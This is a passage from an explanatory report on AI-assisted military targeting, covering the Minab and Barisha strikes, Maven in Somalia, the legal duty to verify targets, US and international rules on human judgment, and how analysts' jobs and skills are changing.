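| The reviewer's screen | It showed the date of the last check | An old entry looked the same as a fresh one |
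| Alerts | Someone saw a warning about this site and dismissed it | No warning appeared, and staff assumed that the software had checked |
| Review time | About as long as in earlier campaigns | Minutes, where earlier reviewers had taken hours |
| Other old entries | Errors were as common in campaigns without Maven | Errors got through more often with Maven |

The data in the last row would be the most useful, because a single strike cannot show whether software makes this type of error more frequent. They would also be the hardest to obtain, since the Pentagon would have to re-check a sample of old targets from several wars.

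The outdated entry is the cause best supported by public evidence, and the strike could hardly have happened without it. The software's contribution is plausible but rests on much thinner reporting. The two explanations are compatible, since stale data explains how the error arose and haste may explain why nobody caught it. General Caine described months or years of planning, which should have been enough time to look at one building again. But Bloomberg reports that an order in late February for an extensive assault left staff with far less time than in earlier wars. Both accounts could be true if planners had built the list slowly and then had only days to finalize it.

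### A correct detection at Barisha

The Minab strike relied on old information, but the information used in a 2019 strike in Syria was only seconds old and was correct, though incomplete. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) draws on Katrina Manson's book to describe Maven's role.

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State group, near the village of Barisha. Most of the American sensors were pointed at the compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, and helicopters fired on the vehicle.

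The strike killed two men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. A third man, Barakat, lost his right arm and partly lost the use of his left hand. He told NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press and had stopped to buy coffee. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. The military opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

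The software succeeded by the standards used to test detectors because it correctly reported a vehicle that the people on duty had overlooked. The detection raises both precision and recall, regardless of whether the three men were fighters or farm workers.

Shabibi describes Maven as helping the military to recognise enemy personnel and vehicles. But unless a vehicle is of a military type, identifying it as an enemy vehicle requires information beyond what the camera shows. Suppose ten vehicles are on the roads around a raid and one carries fighters. A perfect vehicle detector would correctly detect all ten, including the nine carrying people with no part in the fight.

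The public accounts don't cover what else the commander knew or how long the decision took. The commander had to protect a raiding party from a possible attack, and waiting could have led to deaths too. But a detection during a firefight may seem more meaningful than it is. The software may mark every vehicle in view, but it appears to have picked out this one for a reason.

It is also unclear what would have happened without Maven. The vehicle might have driven home unnoticed, or someone might have spotted it a minute later with even less time to think. Finding more objects helps civilians only if someone can then identify the people involved.

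### Civilian harm in Somalia after Maven arrived

A single strike is weak evidence about whether Maven makes war more or less dangerous for civilians. Shabibi's study covers a whole campaign. Airwars published it on 18 November 2026 with The Intercept, where it appeared as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

Maven reached Baledogle, a Somali airbase that housed US special forces, in December 2017. By then the United States had carried out covert raids and drone strikes in Somalia for more than a decade, mainly against the armed group al-Shabaab. Developers first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating the software, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan.

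The study finds that civilian harm rose after Maven was introduced. It finds no evidence for the claim by Maven's advocates that the software reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This challenge is useful because people who say a system saves lives should be able to show that it does.

But the rise doesn't prove that Maven caused the harm. In March 2017, nine months before the software arrived, President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia. A change like that can increase both the number of strikes and the risk to civilians in each one. Deaths can also rise because there are more strikes, even if each one is less deadly on average. Suppose 30 strikes a year kill an average of 0.5 civilians each, or 15 in total. If the number of strikes doubles to 60 and the average falls to 0.4, 24 civilians die, which is 60 percent more.

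Deaths per strike would be a better measure, but it also changes when commanders attack different targets, such as houses instead of camps. The quality of the records may change too. Once journalists and researchers start to investigate a campaign, they find deaths that nobody would have counted a few years earlier.

It is also uncertain how much the troops used Maven. Special operations troops in Somalia disconnected the early software before they gradually accepted it, so some strikes after December 2017 probably did not use Maven. That weakens the case for blaming Maven for the rise and, equally, for crediting it with any improvement. Shabibi notes that the number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that used Maven's algorithms is still classified. Without a record of which strikes used Maven, a before-and-after comparison has to treat every later strike as if it had.

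A lack of evidence for a benefit also doesn't prove that there is none, because a real improvement could easily go unnoticed. Suppose one strike in ten kills civilians, and there are 50 strikes before the software arrives and 50 after. If the software halves the risk, the expected number of harmful strikes falls from 5 to 2.5. Chance alone often produces a difference of that size.

A stronger study would compare strikes with and without Maven during the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets. Strikes in Iraq and Syria can't serve as the comparison group, because Maven arrived there in December 2017 as well. The Pentagon presumably has the records for such a study.

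The best evidence of benefit still comes from a handful of cases. In the Somali raid and at Barisha, software found a person and a vehicle that people had missed. These cases show that software can add to what people see, but they don't show that it reduces civilian deaths, and at Barisha it may have increased them. The tool that reportedly detected the changes at Minab is a more promising example, because acting on its finding would have taken a school off a target list.

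### What the age and source of a record reveal

A reviewer can often catch a wrong label by looking at the image, but can catch some other mistakes only if the display also shows where each record came from and when a person last checked it.

An outdated description can look current, because "factory" appears the same on a screen whether somebody confirmed it last week or in 2013. A date helps only if it is the right one. Software that copies an old entry into a new system may stamp it with the date of the copy, and a reviewer would then mistake a 2013 judgment for a recent one. The display therefore needs to show at least when a person last checked the entry and when the image they used was taken.

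With those dates, software could flag any site with a newer image than the one behind its description. This rule would have flagged the Minab site for about a decade. But satellites now photograph most places so often that the rule would soon flag nearly every entry. Change detection can shorten the list by flagging only sites that look different from the image used in the last check. Suppose it picks out 2,000 planned targets and each takes one person 15 minutes to check. That is 500 hours, or a little over four days for 20 people each checking for six hours a day. A staff could manage this with months to prepare, but not in a weekend.

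Several records that agree provide only one confirmation if they all come from the same source. A target may appear in the DIA's database, on Central Command's list and on the MSS map because the list and the map both copied the database. The Washington Post's sources said that many of the sites for the Iran campaign came from Israeli intelligence, though it is unclear whether Israeli information had any part in the Minab strike. A reviewer who can't see where an entry came from doesn't know whom to ask about it.

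A display can't show a note stored in a system it doesn't search. If an analyst did record the school in 2019 in an unconnected tool, the reviewer's screen in 2026 would have shown no objection to the target, just as if nobody had ever found one. Listing the sources searched and those left out would at least make that gap visible. Palantir's new checks have the same limit, because they can find inconsistencies only in the data they can access.

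Showing the age of a record is not enough if people can ignore it. CNN's sources said officials ignored warnings to save time. A firmer rule would keep an old record off the strike list until a named person had compared it with a recent image. A commander could still override the rule in an emergency, but the system would log who did so.

None of this would have helped much at Barisha, where the detection was only seconds old. The useful entry there would have shown that the detection came from one camera, that there was no earlier record of the vehicle, and that nobody had identified the people inside.

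## What the rules require of the person who approves

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to check a target before they strike it, but no treaty specifies how long a reviewer must look or what the screen must show. Military policies fill some of that gap, but most of them apply to weapons, so they don't cover detections on a map.

### The duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, and not a civilian, a civilian building or something under special protection, such as a hospital. An attacker must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

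More than 170 states have joined the treaty, including Britain, Ukraine and Russia. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. Customary law, which binds states through general practice even without a treaty, imposes nearly the same duty, and Human Rights Watch applies it to the war with Iran.

The treaty does not define "feasible". When Britain ratified it, the government took the word to mean what is "practicable or practically possible" given the humanitarian and military circumstances at the time. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal called the duty "high but not absolute". It expected commanders to set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence, and to have their forces use available technical means to identify targets.

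A detection can be part of that verification but can't replace it, because even a correct detection doesn't show whose vehicle it is or who is inside. The treaty sets no minimum level of precision. The Pentagon's law of war manual, revised in 2023, tells commanders to presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates a military objective.

Software can also make the duty more demanding. Comparing old and new images of 2,000 planned targets by hand may be impractical in a busy week. If a program can do it overnight, "everything feasible" arguably includes running the program. Lack of time can still excuse a shorter check, but a commander who could have postponed the strike would have a weak case for saying another look was not feasible.

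The duty also applies to people who never see the individual detection. A commander who sets the pace of an operation, or approves a low standard for adding targets to a list, is planning an attack and so has the duty. It does not apply to an analyst who is only counting trucks for a weekly report.

Failing in this duty is not automatically a crime. Human Rights Watch argues that the reported findings on the Minab strike show a violation that was more than "a blameless mistake", but it adds that a war crime requires someone to have acted deliberately or recklessly. The tribunal's committee made a similar distinction about the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. It thought that the aircrew was not responsible for being given the wrong target, and that senior leaders should not be charged for relying on another agency's wrong information. The United States still paid compensation,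 so a state can end up paying for an attack based on bad data even when no individual is criminally liable.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy, the Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive is binding inside the Pentagon, but it is not a statute, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress.

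The directive does not define "appropriate levels" of human judgment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the phrase does not require manual human control. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government said the right level can differ between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. A commander might therefore exercise judgment by deciding where and when to release a weapon, without approving each target it hits.

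Other parts of the directive are more concrete. Trained operators must be able to understand the display easily, see the system's status and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The relevant staff must be able to audit the data sources. The military services have to certify that operators are trained, test the system against an enemy who adapts, and watch for changes in the system's surroundings that call for more testing. These duties address many of the problems that reviewers of detections face, including model drift.

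Whether the duties apply depends on where the detector runs:

| Where the detector runs | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| In a missile that picks and hits its own target | Yes, normally with senior approval before development and again before use |
| On an armed drone, marking vehicles for an operator who picks the target | Yes, but without the special senior approval |
| On an unarmed surveillance drone | No |
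| On NGA's servers or in the MSS | Probably not |

The last answer follows from an exclusion for systems "that are not weapon systems". The MSS seems to fit this exclusion, because the artillery can fire without it and many people use it for work that has nothing to do with weapons. A lawyer could make a weak case that the MSS becomes part of a weapon system when it sends coordinates to the artillery, because the Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with "all related equipment" needed for self-sufficiency.

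The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system expressly includes "cuing potential targets to operators" and ranking targets that an operator has selected. Software in the MSS does much the same work. The line is therefore odd for a reviewer, because rules on display design and training apply to a box around a truck on an armed drone's screen, but probably not to the same box on a headquarters map.

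CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should cover software as well as munitions. Under its proposal, any agent, including software that commands munitions, would count as an autonomous weapon system if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That would prepare the directive for future systems but change little for today's MSS, where a person approves each strike. For the directive to apply to the MSS, the Pentagon would have to classify it as semi-autonomous. The MSS would still not need the special senior approval, but the rules on testing, displays and training would apply.

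The directive sets one useful limit on approving targets in bulk. An operator may select "a particular formation of enemy tanks", but a model of tank is too general to count as a selected target group. An officer who approves 12 marked launchers has selected targets, though nothing in the directive prevents the officer from approving all 12 in 12 seconds. If the officer instead sets a weapon to attack any launcher it finds, the weapon counts as operating autonomously under the directive.

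The Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles, adopted in 2020, apply more widely because they cover all of its AI. They require staff to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to remain responsible for the AI they use. They also call for auditable methods and data, and for testing within well-defined uses. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog in which officials said that AI projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's guidelines. The projects surveyed included target recognition.

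### Changes in 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon issued a strategy for an "AI-first" force. It calls for redesigning military workflows and operational concepts around current AI capabilities, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The wish for speed was not new, since the Pentagon's 2023 strategy had already listed "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" as a goal. (A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.)

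On paper, the new strategy is compatible with Directive 3000.09. The directive protects human judgment in the design and use of weapons, while much of the redesign concerns the staff work that comes before a weapon is chosen. The directive would therefore probably not prevent a redesign from removing the handovers at which someone used to check the work again.

The Pentagon also ordered that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. In February and March, the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms that barred using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. If vendors can't set limits by contract, the only limits left are the law and the Pentagon's own policies, so gaps in the directive matter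 more.

On 5 June, President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required yearly reviews afterward. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text since then, so the 2023 version remains the public one.

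The memorandum requires all AI that national security agencies adopt, not only AI in weapons, to be controllable. It defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". The requirement covers the MSS but sets no standard for individual approvals. The memorandum also rescinded a 2024 Biden administration order and its guidance, which had required human oversight and operator training for high-impact uses of AI. Agencies had 90 days to write a replacement policy and 120 days to create a training curriculum on AI's capabilities and limits.

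Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth on 12 June to ask how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems", and which civilian harm staff would deal with the risks of such systems. A draft bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) would turn the human-judgment rule into law and require personnel to "consistently monitor" AI-enabled autonomous weapons. A statute would be harder to change than a directive, but the bill's wording would leave out software that only recommends targets.

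### International pledges and Ukraine's statement

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, comes closest to describing what a reviewer needs. More than 50 states have endorsed it, agreeing that people who use or approve the use of military AI should have enough training to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The US State Department counts decision support and the fusion of ISR data as military AI, so the pledge covers analysts who use these systems. But the declaration is not legally binding, and states face no penalty for failing to provide the training.

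The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2024 the chair of its expert group, the GGE on LAWS, proposed a draft called the rolling text, which the group has been revising since. *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. A system that finds a target and waits for a person to approve the strike falls outside that description.

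The draft is not binding, and the group recorded that no part of it has consensus until all of it does. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists a later version from 5 June 2026 and a final report. The treaty's members scheduled a review conference for 16–20 November, but any new protocol they agree on would bind only the states that join it. Russia and the United States have opposed new binding rules, arguing that existing law is enough.

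The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine states in a news release that a human operator makes the final decision on selecting and engaging a target. Ukraine's binding duty to verify targets comes instead from Additional Protocol I. The release also describes drones that lock onto a target and continue toward it after losing contact with the operator. Once contact is lost, nobody can withdraw the operator's decision, even if a civilian car pulls up beside the target.

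| Rule | Is it binding? | Does it reach software that only detects or recommends? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to verify | Yes, on states, by treaty or custom | Yes, when people use the output to plan or decide an attack |
| Directive 3000.09 | Inside the Pentagon | Only as part of a weapon system |
| AI Ethical Principles | Inside the Pentagon | Yes |
| "AI-first" strategy | Inside the Pentagon | Yes, but it mainly promotes adoption |
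| NSPM-11 | On US national security agencies | Yes |
| Political Declaration | No | Yes |
| UN rolling text | No | Not under the December 2025 wording |
| Ukraine's operator statement | No | Only at the final decision to attack |

### The argument over the approval button

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives that cannot pass laws, held a hearing on military AI and human rights. Oliverio reports that witnesses were concerned about weapons that choose their own targets, and also warned that AI can shape the decisions leading up to a strike while a person remains formally responsible for the final decision.

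Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." Mysyshyn doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene before it did harm, and said that AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes. In many situations, according to Mysyshyn, the person who makes the final decision lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the software.

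Military leaders who defend the present arrangement reply first that commanders remain answerable. Admiral Cooper, for example, insists that people will always decide what to shoot. Wood also makes this case, on philosophical grounds, arguing that the human "handlers" of opaque AI bear clear, traceable responsibility for the results. But Wood expects handlers to have the understanding and judgment to use the system responsibly. An officer who cannot tell when the software is likely to be wrong doesn't meet that condition, so Wood's view supports part of Mysyshyn's case.

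NSPM-11 states that commanders remain "responsible and accountable", but that sentence refers to obligations concerning free speech, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties, so it does not settle the matter either. Commanders' responsibility for strikes comes from the law of armed conflict and military law.

It is also plausible that faster tools free time for judgment, since Cukor recalled that gathering data once took 97 percent of the time. Suppose a target takes an hour to prepare, with 55 minutes of gathering and five of judgment, and software cuts the gathering to five minutes. The officer could still handle one target an hour and spend 55 minutes judging it, or handle six an hour and give each the same five minutes as before. Both would count as faster targeting, but only the first option improves the judgment, and none of the rules above requires a commander to choose it.

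An officer also exercises control before a strike, while a court or a superior can hold the officer to account afterward. The prospect of being held to account gives the officer a reason to be careful, but it does not provide a newer image or more time to decide.

### Four conditions for a real approval

An approval counts as a judgment only if the reviewer can reach a different answer and others can check how the reviewer reached this one. This requires information, time, authority to refuse and a record of the reasons.

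| Condition | What the reviewer needs | Rules that require it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The image, its date and source, and the software's known weaknesses | The duty to verify, in general terms. Directive 3000.09 for weapon systems. The Political Declaration, through training |
| Time | Long enough to open a second source when the first leaves doubt | Only the duty to verify, and only by implication |
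| Authority to refuse | The power to stop or delay the target without proving the software wrong | The duty to cancel or suspend an attack. Directive 3000.09 keeps target selection with the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon |
| Record of reasons | A note of what the reviewer compared and why it was enough | None expressly. The directive and the AI Ethical Principles require auditable technology |

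The rules on information are the most developed, but the most detailed ones cover only the weapon system itself. Accrediting a detection model helps here only if the person looking at the box it draws around an object is told the model's limits.

No rule sets a minimum time for review. Directive 3000.09 limits how long a weapon may take to complete an attack, but that doesn't prevent a reviewer from deciding too fast. A fixed minimum would be a poor idea, because 30 seconds may be plenty for a tank in an open field and far too little for a building in a town. A unit could instead require certain steps before approval, such as opening an image newer than the target's description, and let those steps determine how long the review takes.

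When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I, it declared that the duty to cancel an attack extends only to people with the authority and practical possibility to do so. On that reading, an analyst who can flag a doubt but cannot stop a strike has no duty to stop it. A headquarters that reduces its reviewers' power therefore also reduces their legal responsibility, and the duty falls to higher commanders who are less likely to have looked at the image.

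The missing record matters most after something has gone wrong. Human Rights Watch points out that governments have to investigate possible war crimes by their own forces. An audit of the software can show which box appeared and when, but if the log holds only a name, a time and the word "approved", it looks the same for an officer who compared three images as for one who opened none. One added line, such as "radar from 14:10 shows same vehicle, no houses within 300 metres", would be enough to tell them apart, because an investigator could check whether that radar image existed and what it showed.

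## Which military jobs grow and which shrink

Since 2024 the US Army, the US Navy and Ukraine have announced new jobs for people who work with AI or robots, but none of these jobs is primarily to review detections. That work has gone to image analysts, targeting staff and duty officers who already had other duties, so much of the change is happening within existing jobs. The change is easiest to see by looking at each task in an analyst's shift, because software takes over tasks one at a time.

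### The analyst's shift, task by task

Susan Kalweit, then NGA's director of analysis, estimated some years ago that analysts spent up to half their time on familiar activity in familiar places, where everybody was already looking (Lopez, *Artificial Intelligence Can Free Imagery Analysts to Focus More on the Unknown*). She estimated that they spent less than a tenth on unfamiliar activity in unfamiliar places, such as working out where and when Russia might move into central Europe.

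In a 40-hour week, an analyst spends up to 20 hours on routine monitoring and less than four on the hardest work. If software halved the monitoring, the analyst could spend nearly 14 hours on the hardest work, provided managers didn't use the ten freed hours to cover more places or cut posts.

Kalweit's analysts welcomed help with detecting changes and identifying objects. They also wanted software to suggest explanations that they could test with colleagues, but not to tell them what an activity meant. Language models can now do both, so whether they only suggest explanations or also do the interpreting depends on how each analyst uses them. In DefenseScoop's *NGA taking cautious approach to AI adoption in human resources* (2026), Jay Harless, NGA's director of human development, says the agency will never use AI for final assessments and decision-making. But an analyst who signs an assessment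 drafted by software has done less interpreting than one who wrote it.

The clerical task of logging has gained a second purpose at NGA, because analysts' recorded observations now feed the agency's AI, as MeriTalk reports. A careless entry can therefore degrade the AI's output as well as mislead a colleague. Another clerical task, preparing briefings, may be automated, like counting. Ukraine is testing SPECTR, a system that analyses battlefield data, automates headquarters tasks and predicts Russian manoeuvres, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s New SPECTR AI Platform Aims to Outsmart Russian Forces*.

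| Task | What software does | What people still do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | Marks objects in video and images | Check the marks and search some unmarked footage | The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine puts detection at 70 percent of visible equipment, so people have to find the rest |
| Counting | Nearly all of it | Check a sample | NGA sends out some products that no person has touched |
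| Logging | Records type, time and place | Add judgments and reasons | MeriTalk reports that NGA's AI uses analysts' observations. A Ukrainian duty officer still typed in coordinates |
| Comparing | Flags differences between old and new images | Decide whether a change matters | Automated tools did about 30 percent of NGA's basic analytic work by March 2026 |
| Interpreting | Suggests explanations | Decide what the activity means | A statement of policy in DefenseScoop and the preferences that Lopez describes |
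| Briefing | Drafts text and summaries | Present the findings and answer questions | Thin. UNITED24 Media describes a system still in testing |

Software in service already does part of the work for the first four tasks. The last two rows are based mostly on what officials intend, so they are the most likely to change.

Posts that consist of a single task near the top of the table are most at risk. In the old Air Force crew, one analyst only watched the video, and elsewhere people spent hours typing vehicle counts into slides. The analyst who spoke to the pilot and the troops had a mixture of tasks, so that post is harder to replace. Most of the exposed posts are junior, which causes a training problem later.

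### Jobs that already exist

NGA has changed its entry rules. In June 2026 its associate operations director, Rear Admiral Michael Baker, told a conference that every new recruit "has to prove some capability of AI and data management", Novelly reports. Recruits and current staff must also take training in both subjects. The requirement is vague, and NGA does not appear to have published a test or a minimum score, so a recruit might qualify by being good at writing prompts without knowing what recall is.

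The rule will probably raise general competence without creating a group of people who can test a detection model. The agency is also reassessing which qualifications its entry-level jobs should require, as part of a change it expects to take three to five years, according to CyberScoop's *Spy agency officials say job loss anxiety, moving fast ‘safely’ among top*.

The US Army created a career field, 49B, for AI and machine-learning officers on 31 October 2025. The officers are to receive graduate-level training and practice in building, deploying and maintaining AI systems, according to the Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (2025). Serving officers could apply in January and early February 2026 and were due to change fields by 1 October. DefenseScoop could not establish how many officers the Army wanted, according to its article *Army creates AI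 career field, pathway for officers to join* (2025).

The Army says 49B officers will help commanders decide faster, improve supply and manage robots. It doesn't mention testing detection models or auditing their output, but a 49B officer on a headquarters staff would be the obvious person to warn a commander that nobody has tested a model in snow. Officers are more likely to give such warnings if the Army judges them by how many systems they hold back as well as how many they introduce.

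The Army also has two smaller groups. The first is software specialists among its warrant officers, technical experts who rank between sergeants and commissioned officers. Morris (2026), in *Army Software Factory NCOs become warrant officers*, names seven who graduated from warrant officer school in June. The second is a reserve unit of technology executives who advise senior leaders part-time. The Army commissioned the first of these executives in June 2025, from companies including Meta and Palantir, and has since added three more, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps*. The executives know the technology well, but one from Palantir would have a conflict of interest in judging the company's own MSS.

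The US Navy created an enlisted occupation for robotics in 2024. The first intake was "small and highly selective", DefenseScoop reported, and drew mainly on sailors who already worked with unmanned vehicles. The Navy's *Establishment of Robotics Warfare Specialist Rating Fact Sheet* (2024) gives no headcount. The Navy planned to start new recruits at the school for electronics technicians until a dedicated school opened in fiscal year 2026.

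The U.S. Navy's *Robotics Warfare Specialist (RW)* (2026) lists about 80 maintenance tasks for specialists, but only 16 for operating sensors and analysing data after a mission. Those 16 are close to the old processing, exploitation and dissemination (PED) work. Junior sailors analyse sensor data, combine readings from several sensors and write imagery reports, and sailors one grade higher supervise the data processing. In 2024 the Navy said it wanted a team that could "provide input in machine-learning feedback processes". The 2026 task list for specialists doesn't mention machine learning, so a sailor could qualify without reporting a detector's mistakes to its developers.

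### Engineers, labellers and testers

Ukraine launched its Defence AI Center "A1" in March 2026 with £500,000 from Britain. Its chief executive, Danylo Tsvok, said A1 would be the government's "in-house developer of technical products for the defence sector" (Macaulay, 2026, *Ukraine gets down to AI business*). Its main focus is data processing, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defense AI Center "A1"*. The centre is to set common data standards and build simulations in which developers can test software before troops receive it.

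Common standards matter to reviewers because drone units, companies and ministries have developed their tools separately. If one unit labels a vehicle "tank" and another labels it "T-72", somebody has to reconcile the labels before training a model on both datasets. Macaulay also raises the concern that central oversight could slow the improvisation that has served Ukraine well, but Tsvok expects the centre to speed up development.

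A1's vacancies give a fair picture of the work that goes into a detection. dev.ua's *Defense AI Center "A1" at the Ministry of Defense is looking for* lists machine-learning, data and security engineers, programmers for onboard devices, a business analyst, a lawyer and an interface designer. It lists no separate post for a model tester. The interface designer may affect supervision more than the job title suggests, because the screen determines whether a reviewer sees how old an image is.

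Some Ukrainian brigades hire their own engineers. The Unmanned Systems Forces' vacancy *Machine Learning Engineer*, for a drone unit, combines the work of several people. The engineer cleans and labels combat video, trains the model, installs it on the drone's computer and measures how well it recognises objects. An engineer who sees an error can fix it the same day. But the engineer is also checking their own work, so a second person should label the test images.

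Labelling in the United States is mostly contract work, and the number of jobs may not keep growing for long. If the AI agents that Edwards describes come to draw most of the boxes, the remaining labellers will spend their time on difficult cases, much as reviewers of detections do.

Testers need the most experience. One senior vacancy on USAJOBS, the US government's recruitment site, requires at least ten years in AI or a related technical field and a record of assessing whether systems suit their mission. The Ukrainian engineer needs only one year of hands-on machine learning, which can come from personal projects. The gap is partly because the US post is much more senior, but also because a country at war can't wait as long for experienced candidates.

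### Other countries, and what is still a plan

Other European forces have mostly changed their organisations and published little about individual jobs. Britain's *Strategic Defence Review* (2025) recommended a "Digital Warfighter" group so that software and AI specialists could deploy alongside combat troops. Germany's Cyber and Information Domain Service, whose work includes satellite reconnaissance, became a separate branch of the armed forces in 2024. In the same year France set up a defence AI agency, AMIAD, which develops software in-house as A1 does. None of these changes shows how many people check detections.

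| Job or programme | Status | Published number |
|---|---|---|
| US Army AI officer (49B) | Created in October 2025 | No target given |
| US Army software technician | Exists | Seven graduates named in June 2026 |
| US Navy robotics specialist | Created in 2024 | No headcount given |
| Engineers at Ukraine's A1 | Centre open and recruiting | No headcount given |
| Warrant officers in the US Army's AI field | Under consideration in December 2025 | None |
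| Britain's Digital Warfighter group | Recommended in June 2025 | None |
| Ukraine's training programme for defence AI | Planned for December 2027 | None |

The Ukrainian programme will include training camps and rotations between the defence ministry, companies and research institutes, according to a plan from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation. It would suit people who label and test models, since they need to see both the front line and the laboratory. But such plans can stall. In July 2025 Ukraine announced K4, a programme for military AI start-ups with grants for four winners, and Macaulay found that the winners had never been named.

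### Fewer analysts, or more analysis?

Many people at NGA expect automation to cost them their jobs. The agency's deputy director of human development, Sasha Muth, told an audience that "there's a lot of fear" about this, as CyberScoop reports. The opposing argument is that cheaper processing leads commanders to ask for more analysis. Both outcomes are possible under the same formula:

analysts needed = reports requested × hours per report ÷ hours each analyst works

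Suppose a unit writes 1,000 reports a week, each report takes three hours, and each analyst has 30 productive hours a week. The unit needs 100 analysts. If software cuts the time per report to one hour and requests stay the same, it needs about 33. If requests triple, it still needs 100, and if they quadruple, it needs about 133. The number of analysts rises only if demand grows by a larger factor than the time per report falls.

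NGA's figures suggest a much smaller saving so far. If automating 30 percent of basic analytic work saves 30 percent of the hours spent on it, and basic work takes half of an analyst's time (the upper end of Kalweit's estimate), analysts save 15 percent of their hours. Demand then has to grow by only 18 percent (1 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.18) to keep them all busy. The amount of imagery has grown far more than that, and the number of MSS users roughly doubled in 2026.

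Demand for analysts may shrink even as more people use the software and ask more questions, because an officer who once sent a question to an analyst can now ask the software. The officer may also be less able than an analyst to recognise a bad answer.

The available staffing figures don't show whether AI increases or reduces the need for staff. NGA has about 14,500 civilian, military and contract staff, according to its website. Novelly reports that the agency is rebuilding after the Trump administration's 2025 cuts, but it's unclear how many people left. Those cuts were part of a drive to reduce the government's headcount, so they are poor evidence that software replaced anyone. The new hiring is also poor evidence that AI creates demand, because the agency may only be filling empty posts. The Air Force's ground network had 5,400 people in 2017, but there appears to be no comparable public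 figure for 2026. The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 is too uncertain to help.

The most likely result over the next few years is that fewer people watch each sensor and the total number of analysts depends mainly on budgets. Before adopting AI, armed forces already had far more data than they could examine, so analysts can spend the hours it saves on that backlog. The danger is that a headquarters cuts staff because it expects savings that haven't arrived. Staff cuts and overreliance on software reportedly both contributed to the Minab strike.

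### Bainbridge and the loss of skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the training problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plant operators. Designers automate a process partly because they think people are unreliable, but then leave people to do whatever they couldn't automate, watch the machine, and take over when it fails.

Bainbridge argued that this arrangement weakens the skills it depends on. People lose skills they don't use, and they gain a working knowledge of a process only by acting on it and seeing the results. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore be out of practice when the alarm sounds. Operators also tend to take over when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than normal. Bainbridge added that the first supervisors of an automated plant had learned by running it manually, but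 their successors would not have that experience.

Image analysts are in a similar position. A person who has watched hundreds of hours of raw video knows how a truck looks through haze and how a farmyard changes between morning and evening. That knowledge helps them notice when the software wrongly flags a grain trailer. New analysts used to acquire it while counting and logging, the junior tasks that software takes over first. If 8 percent of a unit's analysts leave each year and people who have only worked with software replace them, half the unit will lack experience with raw video after a little over eight years.

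Muth's biggest fear is that NGA will lose a lot of expertise within five years because it has automated the tasks people used to learn their trade by doing. According to DefenseScoop, Muth was speaking mainly about human resources staff, so the remark isn't evidence about image analysts, though the mechanism would be the same for them.

Later research on pilots supports part of Bainbridge's argument. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who stayed mentally involved while the automation flew had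 kept more of these mental skills. Analysts may likewise remember which buttons to press after they have lost the ability to notice that something is wrong.

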